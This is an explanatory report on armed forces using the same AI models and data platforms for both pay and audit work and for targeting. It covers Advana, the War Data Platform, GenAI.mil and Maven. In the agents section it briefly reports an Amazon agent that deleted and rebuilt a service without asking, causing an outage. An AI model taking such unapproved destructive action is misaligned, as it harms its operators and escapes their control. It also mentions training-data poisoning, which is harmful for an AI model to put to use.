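# When one organisation uses the same AI for administration and for targeting

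## What is shared when one organisation uses AI for both pay and targeting

Mixed deployment is the use of one AI model or software platform for both administrative and lethal work within one organisation, usually an armed force. For example, a clerk might ask a language model why a sergeant's housing allowance stopped in March, while an intelligence officer in the same force asks the same model to summarise reports on a suspected rocket launcher. General-purpose models make this possible because developers train them on broad data and customers can use them for many tasks without rebuilding them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) observes that most of the public evidence on procurement comes from the United States, and so from the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War.

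People often call such systems "dual-use", a phrase with two older meanings. In export control, a dual-use item is a product, program or technology with both civilian and military applications, and the label helps decide whether a seller needs a licence to send it abroad. In the law of war, a dual-use object is one that serves civilians and an enemy's forces at once, such as a bridge or a power station. An attacker must ask whether the object contributes effectively to military action, whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and how much civilian harm to expect. Drinkall uses the phrase in the law-of-war sense. Mixed deployment fits neither meaning, because pay and targeting are both military functions, nothing has to cross a border, and the system belongs to the attacker.

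### The armed force as an employer

Most of the paperwork in an armed force is similar to that of any large company. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS) pays American soldiers and the Department of Defense's civilian staff, retirees and main contractors. In fiscal 2025 it processed 132 million pay transactions for 6.6 million people or accounts, paid 12.4 million commercial invoices and disbursed $652 billion. Congress gave the department $861.5 billion in discretionary funds that year, according to the department's *Management's Discussion and Analysis*. Of that, $185.6 billion went to military personnel, $339.0 billion to operation and maintenance (which covers civilian pay, training, fuel and repair parts) and $174.0 billion to procurement.

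Much of this money goes to outside firms. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts the department's unclassified contract obligations at $521 billion. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) that professional support was the largest category of services defence agencies bought and fixed-wing aircraft the largest category of products.

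Armed forces have had software for administrative work for some time. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military AI by function and includes three office systems. GAMECHANGER searches the Pentagon's policy documents and flags gaps and conflicts among them. Ask Sage offers American officials language models for coding, purchasing and compliance work. The German armed forces use iFinder, which combines document search with a chatbot. The survey rates GAMECHANGER fairly favourably because it mostly retrieves documents and writes little. It is more critical of general chatbots, because a model that paraphrases a regulation may replace a legal term with an everyday near-synonym, and a clerk who relies on the paraphrase may then break the rule.

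### The layers that two offices can share

The phrase "the same AI" can refer to any of five layers.

The lowest layer that the two uses can share is the model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to an input. A vendor can install copies of the same weights on several separate networks. The next layer is the computing environment, meaning the servers and network that run the model, together with the most sensitive class of information they may hold. The Pentagon grades commercial cloud environments by "impact level". Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs little protection. Level 4 admits controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records, which is not secret but is restricted by law or policy. Level 6 admits classified information up to secret. Level 5 lies between them, and Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional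 Authorization* describes it as covering both controlled unclassified information and information from national security systems, a category in American law for certain military and intelligence systems that have their own rules. One Level 5 environment can therefore lawfully hold both pay files and some operational military data. The level is a judgement about how information is protected, so it is no evidence that a model gives right answers about pay or operations.

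The third layer is a data platform, which draws records out of many older systems so that people can search and combine them. The application is the layer the user sees, such as a chat window, a form or a map. The last layer is the contract with the vendor, which sets the price, the support and often the permitted uses. A shared platform, in the general sense, is any software through which many users in one organisation reach the same models, data or tools, and it may include several of these layers.

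Suppose that a pay office and a targeting cell both use a model from one vendor:

| Layer | Pay office | Targeting cell | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Vendor's standard model | A copy of the same model | Yes |
| Computing environment | Level 5 cloud | Level 6 cloud | No |
| Data platform | Pay and personnel records | Imagery, intercepts, target lists | No |
| Application | Help-desk assistant | Map with a list of candidate targets | No |
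| Vendor contract | Department-wide agreement | The same agreement | Yes |

The pay and targeting offices use the same model, so a fault in its weights would affect both, even though they keep their data apart and a leak of pay records would not expose the target lists. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a model. A separate network does not protect against a defect already in the model when it arrives. Both offices would also lose the model on the same day if the vendor ended the agreement.

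Suppose an ammunition depot uses the targeting cell's data platform but runs a different vendor's model. A wrong stock figure would pass straight from the depot to the cell, but a defect in either model would not carry over to the other. It is therefore not very informative to say that two offices "share AI" without naming the layer. The same caution applies to real systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal for three million staff, is certified for Level 5. MyChesCo's *War Data Platform Clears Audit-Control Review* reports that the department's central data platform also operates at Level 5. A common level removes one obstacle to connecting the two systems but does not connect them.

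### How targeting works, and where software enters

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to them, lethal or not, so the term covers much more than the attack itself. NATO defines "target" more broadly than the United States, which has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about and schedule in advance, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Both follow roughly the same steps.

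Targeting begins when a sensor or an analyst detects something that might be a target. Software fits most naturally at this step because there are so many images and intercepts to examine. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the data company Palantir that runs image-recognition models over satellite and radar data. They also describe a system from the firm Primer that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it and summarises it in English. Operators then turn more sensors on the object, confirm what it is, fix its position precisely enough for a weapon and track it.

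Nominating a target means proposing a person or object for attack. In a joint force, the land, air and sea components send nominations to the overall commander and explain how attacking each target would achieve the effect they want. The best-known software for this step is Israeli. According to reporters who interviewed intelligence analysts, Lavender scored individuals on signs such as phone contacts, messaging patterns and frequent changes of address, and ranked them as possible targets. A companion system, Gospel, proposed buildings and other structures.

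Staff check nominated targets against the law of war, the rules of engagement and a list of places that forces may not strike, and they estimate the harm to civilians. The commander or a delegate then accepts, rejects or amends a draft list of targets ranked by priority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid making the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" where a strike might hurt civilians or damage property, but software can still supply the estimates and the briefing. Wood and colleagues argue that the way a system frames a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it, so a signature alone does not show that a person weighed the case.

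The last steps in the cycle are the strike and the assessment. The chosen unit attacks on order, and some munitions select the final object themselves within limits that operators have set. Analysts then judge the damage, check whether the munition performed as expected and recommend another strike if it did not. In fast operations, the steps of the cycle merge. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may detect a target and, after a much shorter approval, attack it.

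Drinkall distinguishes tools in this process that improve the picture of the battlefield from tools that propose what to do, such as Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype in which language models draft operational plans. The distinction is useful for specialised products, but a general-purpose model can be either kind of tool depending on the request, because it uses the same skill to condense an intelligence report and to condense a case for attacking something. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence tool and a nomination tool can also make the same mistake at the same rate, and that only the significance of the output differs.

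### Three sample tasks

This section compares the rules and policies for correcting a soldier's pay, forecasting munitions demand and nominating a target.

A model used for pay reads a soldier's orders and the pay rules, finds that an allowance is missing and drafts a correction. A mistake can do real harm to a household, but the soldier can complain and the pay office can send the money later. A model used for targeting combines reports and proposes a person or a building for attack. If the proposal is wrong, nobody can reverse the mistake after the strike. Almost any scheme for sorting AI by risk will separate these two uses.

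Ammunition is a procurement item in the American budget, so someone has to forecast how much to buy. This resembles stock control, but the forecast depends on what the force expects to hit. Under doctrine, targeting staff record how many weapons each target will take and how likely each weapon is to arrive. If *N* is the number of targets, *h* the number of hits needed per target and *p* the probability that a weapon gets through, the expected demand is *N* × *h* / *p*. With 40 targets, two hits each and a probability of 0.8, the force needs about 100 missiles.

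The same formula also works backwards. If the depots hold only 60 missiles, the force can expect to deal with about 24 targets, and someone must decide which 16 to drop. Under the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, planners and logisticians gather data on available munitions and stockpile locations before assigning forces to targets, and these limits affect which targets the force can attack. If a model's forecast is 20 per cent too low, planners may therefore drop one target or move another up the list, even though the model never processed a target's name.

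How the task is classified therefore depends on the test. By budget line it is procurement, by its inputs it may be operational planning, and by its consequences it affects the choice of targets. The time horizon matters too. A headquarters that asks the model how many missiles will be left on Thursday is much closer to a particular strike than a budget office that asks the same model how many to order over five years. A technical concern that Wood and colleagues raise about predictive maintenance applies equally here: in war, when the forecast matters most, a model trained on past records performs badly if the enemy changes the conditions.

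### How capabilities move between functions

Capability spillover is the movement of a model, tool, dataset or working method between administration and targeting, in either direction. Maven Smart System, for example, began as a targeting tool and later took on logistics and budgets.

The most direct link between the two uses is a shared set of model weights. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told DefenseScoop that staff would first use and build with the models, then take them to higher classification levels. Some models were already available at higher levels before the portal opened. Drinkall lists Anthropic's Claude in a Level 6 cloud from November 2024, with intelligence summaries among its uses. Further training can make the copies diverge, though Defense Llama, a planning model that Scale AI made by retraining Meta's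 freely available Llama 3, still retains much of the original.

Administrative and targeting systems can share data without sharing a model. The Pentagon is centralising its financial records in the War Data Platform, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), and more than 300 auditors are checking inventories in warehouses around the world. Stock counts corrected by auditors are also more useful to military planners, if the planners can access them.

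A third route opens when users build their own tools. For example, someone in a finance office might write a small assistant that reconciles invoices with deliveries, and a colleague might copy it, change the column names and run it on ammunition returns. No procurement officer chose the tool for ammunition returns, and probably nobody tested it on them.

Staff habits are harder to trace. An officer who has spent a year accepting a chatbot's drafts after a quick glance may bring that habit to a headquarters post. Wood and colleagues cite a substantial literature on automation bias in decision support, where people trust a machine's suggestion too readily. That literature makes such a carry-over plausible, but it does not establish that a habit formed on emails persists at a targeting desk, where training and supervision are different.

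Administration and targeting can also share contract terms. When GenAI.mil launched, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Drinkall describes the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI as covering planning and targeting. If one agreement permits any lawful use, a permission that seems harmless for office work also covers combat. A dispute over a restriction that the vendor wrote with combat in mind can also put the office service at risk.

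Wood and colleagues would object to treating all this as one subject. They argue that "AI" groups together systems with little in common, and that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. This is true of GAMECHANGER and a guided missile, and it is a good reason not to treat a payroll assistant as a weapon just because its owner also has weapons. The argument has less force where administration and targeting share model weights or records, because a fault or contract change in the shared part then affects both.

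Any mixed deployment raises four questions. Do capabilities built for one function reach the other, and if so, how? Do evaluations cover the actual use? A test examines only certain tasks, users and conditions, so a good score on pay queries is weak evidence of how well the system nominates targets. Do vendors' acceptable-use policies, which set out what customers may do with a product, still apply in practice when the customer is an armed force with its own view of what it needs? How do laws and policies that sort AI into risk tiers that carry stricter or lighter duties treat a system that both corrects pay and forecasts missile stocks?

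## Advana and the War Data Platform: from financial audit to combat data

Advana, short for "advancing analytics", is the Defense Department's platform for gathering records from hundreds of its computer systems. Since January 2026 the department has called the platform's core the War Data Platform. Breaking Defense (2026) traces Advana to 2019, when the office of the comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, tried to join incompatible databases so that the department's books could pass an audit. Seven years later the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the War Data Platform and Maven Smart System, the department's main targeting software, had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran.

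### How an audit tool acquired other uses

An audit of an armed force covers much more than financial records. To confirm the value of a stock of missiles, an auditor has to know how many there are, where they are and whether they work, and a military planner wants to know the same things. By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 petabytes of data from 437 source systems, of which only 50 were financial, according to the DoW inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). Advana sorts the records by business process, including financial management, logistics, and "readiness and global force management", which concerns the state of units and where they could go.

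The comptroller lost control of Advana as its uses spread. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, won a five-year, $647 million contract in 2021 to expand the platform, and the Chief Digital and AI Office took over the platform soon afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). Advana also housed GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool that later moved to GenAI.mil.

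In 2025 the department cancelled a draft tender for follow-on Advana contracts that might have been worth $15 billion over ten years. Outside auditors gave an adverse opinion on Advana's controls for fiscal 2025, as an official confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*. The Pentagon's annual financial report had discussed Advana every year from fiscal 2019 to 2024, but the 2025 edition did not mention it. The official attributed the omission to a new accounting standard and a wish to be concise.

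### What the January 2026 memorandum separated

Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg divided Advana among three teams on 9 January 2026 in the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). The War Data Platform team took the core data integration layer, the software that draws records from source systems and gives other programs a standard way to read them. The Advana for Financial Management team kept the older applications that accountants use and works for the comptroller, who was to have the same independence on the platform as a military service. The third team reviews all the other Advana applications and moves them to the new platform or retires them.

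Feinberg separated the management and the applications. He also told the finance team to use the War Data Platform, and told the data officials who were expanding it for warfighting and intelligence to prioritise financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data. MeriTalk described the change as separating financial data from the platform, but these instructions do not support that reading.

Stanley's testimony in May is closer to MeriTalk's account. He spoke of "decoupling" business functions from frontline needs, with the old Advana environment used for audit and the War Data Platform serving as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. By November, however, the comptroller, Jules Hurst, was describing the two as connected. He told Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, that his staff were moving data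 from the old financial systems into the War Data Platform through Advana for Financial Management. His colleague Shawn Lennon said the team had picked out 70 systems that account for most of the department's financial data and set up recurring feeds from them. Databricks software takes in the data, and Palantir Foundry then reconciles the transactions. Palantir also supplies Maven, though a common supplier does not by itself connect two systems.

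Financial and operational data therefore share a platform but have different applications and managers. A planner needs permission to see the financial records. According to a senior official who replied to the inspector general, Advana's data fall into more than 2,000 categories, each with a data steward who decides who may see it. The separation depends on these permissions, which officials can change without moving any data.

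Accenture Federal Services now has the contract to integrate the platform, worth up to $821 million over five years. The Chief Digital and AI Office has since become the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the new office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor had done.

### How an administrative record reaches a planner

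A stock count shows how data moves through the platform. A storekeeper counts the missiles in a depot and enters the number in a property accounting system. That system sends the record to the central platform through an interface, which may be a cloud service, a file transfer or even an email. The platform converts the record to a common format and files it under logistics. A data steward approves access, and an analyst or an application combines the count with other records, such as transport schedules. If the planners work on a classified network, the count also has to be transferred to that network. In August 2026 the department was still building secure pathways between its networks, an official told DefenseScoop. The planner finally sees the number beside the depot's name.

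Stanley said in September 2026 that the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

A soldier's posting record can be reused in the same way. A personnel office records that a sergeant has joined a new unit, which determines who pays for her and where her orders go. Readiness software may then count her as one of the unit's trained gunners. If she is away on a four-month course, the record is still correct for the personnel office's purposes, but it would mislead a planner about whether she is available.

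In his testimony, Stanley named two datasets that the War Data Platform team had connected during the war, GATES and TRAC2ES. GATES, the Global Air Transportation Execution System, holds records of the cargo and passengers that pass through military air terminals, including bookings and manifests. Transport clerks need these records to load aircraft and charge the right customers, and planners can use them to estimate when a shipment of spare parts will arrive. TRAC2ES, the TRANSCOM Regulating and Command and Control Evacuation System, holds requests to move sick and wounded patients, with medical details and the transport that staff have arranged for each. Planners can use it to estimate how many aircraft and hospital beds the wounded will need.

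Stanley called the sharing "bi-directional", so changes on the operational side, including mistakes, can presumably return to the administrative system. He did not list the fields that the platform exchanges or the applications that receive them, and he did not connect either dataset with the choice of a target. The figure of 13,000 targets covers Maven and the War Data Platform together, and Stanley did not estimate the data platform's contribution. His testimony is good evidence that transport and patient records now support a military operation, but much weaker evidence that they affect what the force attacks.

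### What auditors found, and why the same error can matter more

The inspector general's audit of May 2026 examined the interfaces between Advana and its 387 non-financial source systems. The Chief Digital and AI Office had connected 78 of them without a data sharing agreement, which sets out who must check and correct the data and what restrictions apply to their use. One system outside that count, the Global Decision Support System, which the Air Force uses to manage airlift and tanker missions, had fed Advana for almost three years before officials signed an agreement in October 2024. The office did not automatically tell the owners of source systems when a transfer failed.

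It also had no general checks on whether non-financial data arrived complete and in a valid form, although it ran such checks on financial data. In the three systems that the auditors examined closely, users had written their own checks. Financial data was therefore controlled more closely than data on munitions, which is understandable because accountants built the platform.

Officials told the auditors that they had not thought the federal security standard applied to every source system, and cited staff shortages. Ten of the twelve recommendations remained unresolved when the report came out. DoW OIG did not test the data's accuracy, so the audit shows that errors could pass unnoticed but gives no error rate. The auditors found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data, but those examples included decisions about munitions and the time needed to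 refill stocks.

Separate evidence indicates that the underlying records are poor. DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) lists 26 material weaknesses, meaning serious gaps in control that could let a large misstatement go undetected. The department's property systems often lacked the controls to record an item's location, condition and value correctly, and some assets of the F-35 fighter programme were missing from them.

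In September 2026 the Department of War announced that outside examiners had given the War Data Platform a clean opinion for the period from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. That opinion concerns controls over financial reporting, so it does not resolve the inspector general's findings about non-financial feeds. The department as a whole failed its audit in November for the ninth year running, although clean opinions now cover about 56 per cent of its assets (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*).

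Even a clean financial audit would not make the data fit for planning. Auditors check whether the statements are right in all material respects, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If records show 60 missiles at a depot near the front and 40 at a depot at home, but the true numbers are the other way round, the total is still 100. The balance sheet is correct if the missiles cost the same. At 2.5 missiles per target, as in the earlier munitions example, the planner near the front expects to have enough missiles for 24 targets but has enough for only 16.

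Balance-sheet figures can also mislead planners because they describe one day of the year, while a planner needs this morning's count. They may not show an item's condition either. A missile waiting for a new battery may stay on the books but cannot fly. Planners can hold a reserve or call the depot if they know a figure is doubtful. The inspector general recommended a banner on the platform to warn users where the office had not put controls in place.

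### The dispute over joining the data

The department's first argument is speed. Tom Harker, the deputy chief financial officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to lean on AI to achieve audit goals* (2026) that AI can test a complete set of transactions overnight, a job that once took four to six months. His office uses automation to find the documents behind a payment and AI to pick out details such as the price and invoice date. The auditors then run their own AI tools on the package. On the operational side, Stanley said his office had added dozens of new feeds during the Iran war as commanders asked for them.

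Joining data also gives everyone the same figures to argue about, and people often discover that a record is wrong by comparing it with another. Khan (2026), in *DOD Financial Management*, testimony for GAO, reported that wider use of Advana helped the department avoid at least $5.5 billion in improper payments between 2020 and June 2023. Khan also told Congress that audits had found more than $16 billion in untracked assets and inventory over five years. The department says that after one audit its supply agency was able to fill about 59,000 back orders. In that case accounting work benefited the forces, which is the kind of spillover the department wants. Congress has required the department to obtain a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028.

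Supporters add that the department cannot use AI well without integrating its data first. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of the Chief Digital and AI Office said that none of the department's AI would succeed until its "data house" was in order. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that integration is necessary but asked why, after contracts that "add up to billions", the forces still had no integrated data for planning. Former defence officials were harsher about the Accenture contract, but they spoke anonymously, so their interests are hard to judge.

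Hurst has said that the department cannot modernise all its financial systems in two years, so it is extracting their data and validating it centrally. The more serious objection is Khan's warning that this approach would postpone the repair of weak controls for at least two years. A corrected copy may satisfy an auditor while the depot's own system keeps producing the same mistakes, and each new feed will bring in more of them.

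Joining the data also concentrates access, so someone who altered a feed, by accident or on purpose, could mislead both accountants and planners. The inspector general reviewed the 29 users who could change interface settings or affect how data were processed, and found that 26 had access forms that did not justify their privileges. Fourteen of the forms, all for contractors, had expired, one as long ago as May 2019.

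Keeping the systems apart would remove one of the best ways to find a wrong count, and would not correct it. The case for joining them is therefore strong for audit. For operations, it depends on checks that the inspector general found missing in May, and on whether planners can see how old and how reliable a figure is.

### Pay records

Harker wants "every financial, HR, logistics system" in Advana, which is broad enough to include pay. Data from the Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS) would be among the better controlled. All of the agency's controls reports for fiscal 2025 were favourable, and civilian pay earned a clean opinion for the thirteenth year in a row, according to DFAS. The Pentagon also opened GenAI.mil to DFAS employees, among others, but their use of a chatbot does not give a targeting cell access to pay files.

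Neither Feinberg's memorandum nor Stanley's testimony ties pay data to targeting, but an indirect link is possible. Pay and readiness both depend on the record of where a soldier serves, so a clerk who corrects that record to restore an allowance could also change the reported strength of a unit. That would affect a commander's view of the force available for an operation, though assessing available forces is a separate task from nominating a target.

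## GenAI.mil: one chatbot portal for three million staff

GenAI.mil is a web portal where Defense Department staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini for Government, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Unlike the War Data Platform, it gives each user a general-purpose model, and the user decides what to ask it.

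### Who may use it, and for what

About three million civilian employees, contractors and military personnel may use the portal. Its Level 5 certification, which the War Department (2025) announced at the launch, lets them enter restricted but not classified material. Gemini can search Google and retrieve documents before it answers. The department said that this "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented facts, but it gave no error rate.

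DefenseScoop reported that at the launch Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, named organisational, intelligence and warfighting tasks as the three main kinds of use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's examples ranged from drafting correspondence to analysing drone footage, according to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026). Hegseth also called the site "the future of American warfare". 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* noted that the site seemed to be a custom interface to Gemini for sensitive but unclassified data.

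Staff learned of the portal from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". Some had never seriously used a chatbot and complained to DefenseScoop that they had no clear guidance. Michael said in June 2026 that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training with Google and that others were on a waiting list. Those 50,000 were about one in thirty of the users he claimed at the time.

### How many people use it

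About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the portal opened, mostly through tools that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built in-house. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) treats that number as the portal's starting figure, which makes the portal's growth look steeper than it was.

Most later figures count everyone who has used the portal at least once. Google's Jim Kelly put that total at one million after just over a month (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). It had reached 1.2 million by 23 April 2026 (DefenseScoop 2026, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*) and more than 1.6 million by 23 June, according to the CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley 2026) reported nearly 1.7 million at the start of July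 without saying what period the figure covered. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

Michael said on 12 June that one and a half million people were using AI every day, and Constantin reported this as a count of daily users. Michael was almost certainly giving the total number of people who had ever used the portal, because 1.5 million falls between the April and late June totals and is three times Mazol's later estimate of daily use.

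*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the other figure a day or so after Mazol spoke. The two figures conflict, because a portal cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had in total. Mazol may have been repeating a total from the summer, or the weekly figure may count some people twice, for example if they use more than one model. It seems safe to conclude that more than half the workforce has tried the portal. If Mazol's estimate is right, about one person in six uses it on most days.

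### The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI's ChatGPT was due on GenAI.mil in early July, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing. The military version, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants. Its data stay inside the department's environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on them.

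Grok for Government, the military version of xAI's model, joined the same day. The Pentagon's example uses were market research for staff who buy equipment and supply-chain management for logisticians. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave personnel, logistics and contracting documents as examples for ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). A later section covers the terms on permitted uses in the vendors' contracts.

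Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over the company's contract limits ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor, but the portal had offered only Google's models for nearly nine months.

### What staff do with it, and the 200-hour report

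Most of the reported uses are ordinary office work. Staff draft white papers, job descriptions, briefing notes and purchasing plans, and summarise long documents. OpenAI's product can also help with repetitive tasks such as filling out travel forms.

On 26 June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, the search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil. Stanley said the move would put it in a place open to all employees. This is convenient for a pay clerk who needs the rule on a housing allowance, but it also puts the search tool beside general chatbots. A clerk who asks Gemini for a summary and never opens the regulation may rely on a loose paraphrase, a risk that Wood and colleagues described.

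The best-known claim about time saved is that the portal could cut the staff time needed to draft an annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Michael gave this hypothetical example at a public event transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), in which an employee loads the papers into the portal to produce the draft. He did not name a report or an office, give any data, or say whether the five hours included checking the draft, which could easily take longer than producing it.

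The closest thing to supporting evidence is a story that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told in April. He said a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress, came back about a week later and called it the best they had written in five years. Glassman did not identify the report either, and the team was judging its own work. He told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains, and compared them to the switch from typewriters to Microsoft Word. Some saving is plausible, because chatbots are good at first drafts. But the 97.5 per cent fall is an illustration, and nobody has published a measurement to support it.

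### A limit on secrecy

The rule against classified data keeps much combat work off the portal. Target nominations normally draw on classified intelligence, which analysts may not paste into GenAI.mil. Staff may use the portal to correct a soldier's pay because the records are sensitive but unclassified. For the munitions forecast, unclassified figures may be enough to estimate five years of purchases, but forecasting Thursday's stocks near the front will probably require a classified network.

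Impact levels reflect the damage that a leak would do, not the damage that a wrong answer would do. Secrecy and consequence often go together in an armed force, but not always:

| | Little harm if the answer is wrong | Serious harm if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | A draft citation for an award | An estimate of the aircraft needed to evacuate civilians |
| Secret | Minutes of a routine classified meeting | A target nomination |

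The portal allows both tasks in the first row and neither in the second. The award citation and the evacuation estimate have the same classification level, but the estimate needs far more checking.

The portal's unclassified work goes beyond administration. An official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular automated tools on the portal draft "staff estimates", formal assessments of what an operation requires (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). A person is supposed to review each draft. The portal's task force also works with two combat formations, the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Combat units have administrative work too, so the task force's work with them is not evidence that the portal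 helps to choose targets.

The limit also applies to the portal, not to the models behind it. Mazol said the department would spread frontier models, the most capable ones available, to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which have tighter controls still. In September Michael said users of Maven, the targeting software, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The same families of models therefore serve office staff on one network and targeting staff on another. Michael did not say whether the two groups use identical weights, and Vincent notes that suppliers and deployment methods vary between networks.

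A shortage of computing power may eventually lead the department to use different models for administration and targeting. Stanley said at the September conference that the department lacked capacity and should choose models of the right size for each job. If a small model proves good enough for travel forms, the office and the targeting cell will share less of their AI than they do now.

### Agents that staff build themselves

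Since March 2026, staff have been able to make their own agents on the portal with a tool called Agent Designer. An agent here is a saved assistant that works through a task in several steps, using instructions and documents its maker supplies. The maker describes the job in ordinary language and needs no code. Google presented the tool as a way to automate repetitive administrative tasks. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* described broader uses. Operators could generate after-action reports, analysts could turn unclassified but restricted images into memos, and comptrollers could build apps to analyse financial data.

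By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, an average of about eleven sessions per agent, an official told Breaking Defense. A popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week, so many others must have had hardly any use. The official put use at that time at about 180,000 sessions a week, somewhat below the average since launch, so some of the early activity was probably experimentation. In June the CDAO spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

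An unnamed official with access to the portal gave Vincent a very different account in September: "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." An API lets one program call another. The official also could not use the portal inside an email inbox, and estimated that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

The official's statement cannot be literally true of the whole department, because in July the task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. The two sides most likely mean different things by "agent". Agent Designer makes assistants that run inside Gemini. The official seems to have wanted programs that can work across other software, for instance by reading and answering email, and those need the kind of connection that the portal lacked. But the official did not say so explicitly, and may have lacked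 access to Agent Designer or not known about it.

Breaking Defense describes a case in which an Amazon agent reportedly deleted a software service and rebuilt it without asking, causing a 13-hour outage. An assistant confined to a chat window has fewer ways to do that sort of damage, but it can still produce a bad estimate that someone copies into a plan. Staff can also share their agents with colleagues, so an assistant built for invoices could end up being used for ammunition returns.

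When Breaking Defense asked about safeguards, the official pointed to the Level 5 authorisation and its "rigorous security controls", which protect the data. More relevantly, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the CDAO, said a test team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that include AI.

Pressure to use the tools makes review more important. One official told Vincent of an "edict" that subordinates must put every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted staff to learn a new skill, but they could also come to think that putting work through the chatbot counts as checking it.

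### Is it just another browser?

At the Hudson event, the moderator, Dan Patt, asked Michael about the risk of invented answers and of staff relying on the model instead of thinking for themselves. Michael replied that AI is "not that different" from a web browser and that the same rules apply. He said employees can use a browser to look for things they should not, and the department has policies against it. He added that he was talking about the average employee, not forces in Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

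The comparison depends on a wider argument about general-purpose software. Armed forces have long used the same word processor for leave forms and operation orders, and spreadsheet for canteen budgets and ammunition tables. Nobody treats the spreadsheet as a weapon. The person who signs an order is responsible for it, and the rules apply to that person's conduct. Michael made a related point when he described AI as a "horizontal general layer" for office, intelligence and warfighting uses.

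Much of this argument is right. If a clerk uploads a secret file or asks for something forbidden, the problem is the clerk's conduct, and the existing rules for browsers and email are a sensible model. Banning all software used for both administration and targeting would also leave an armed force without email.

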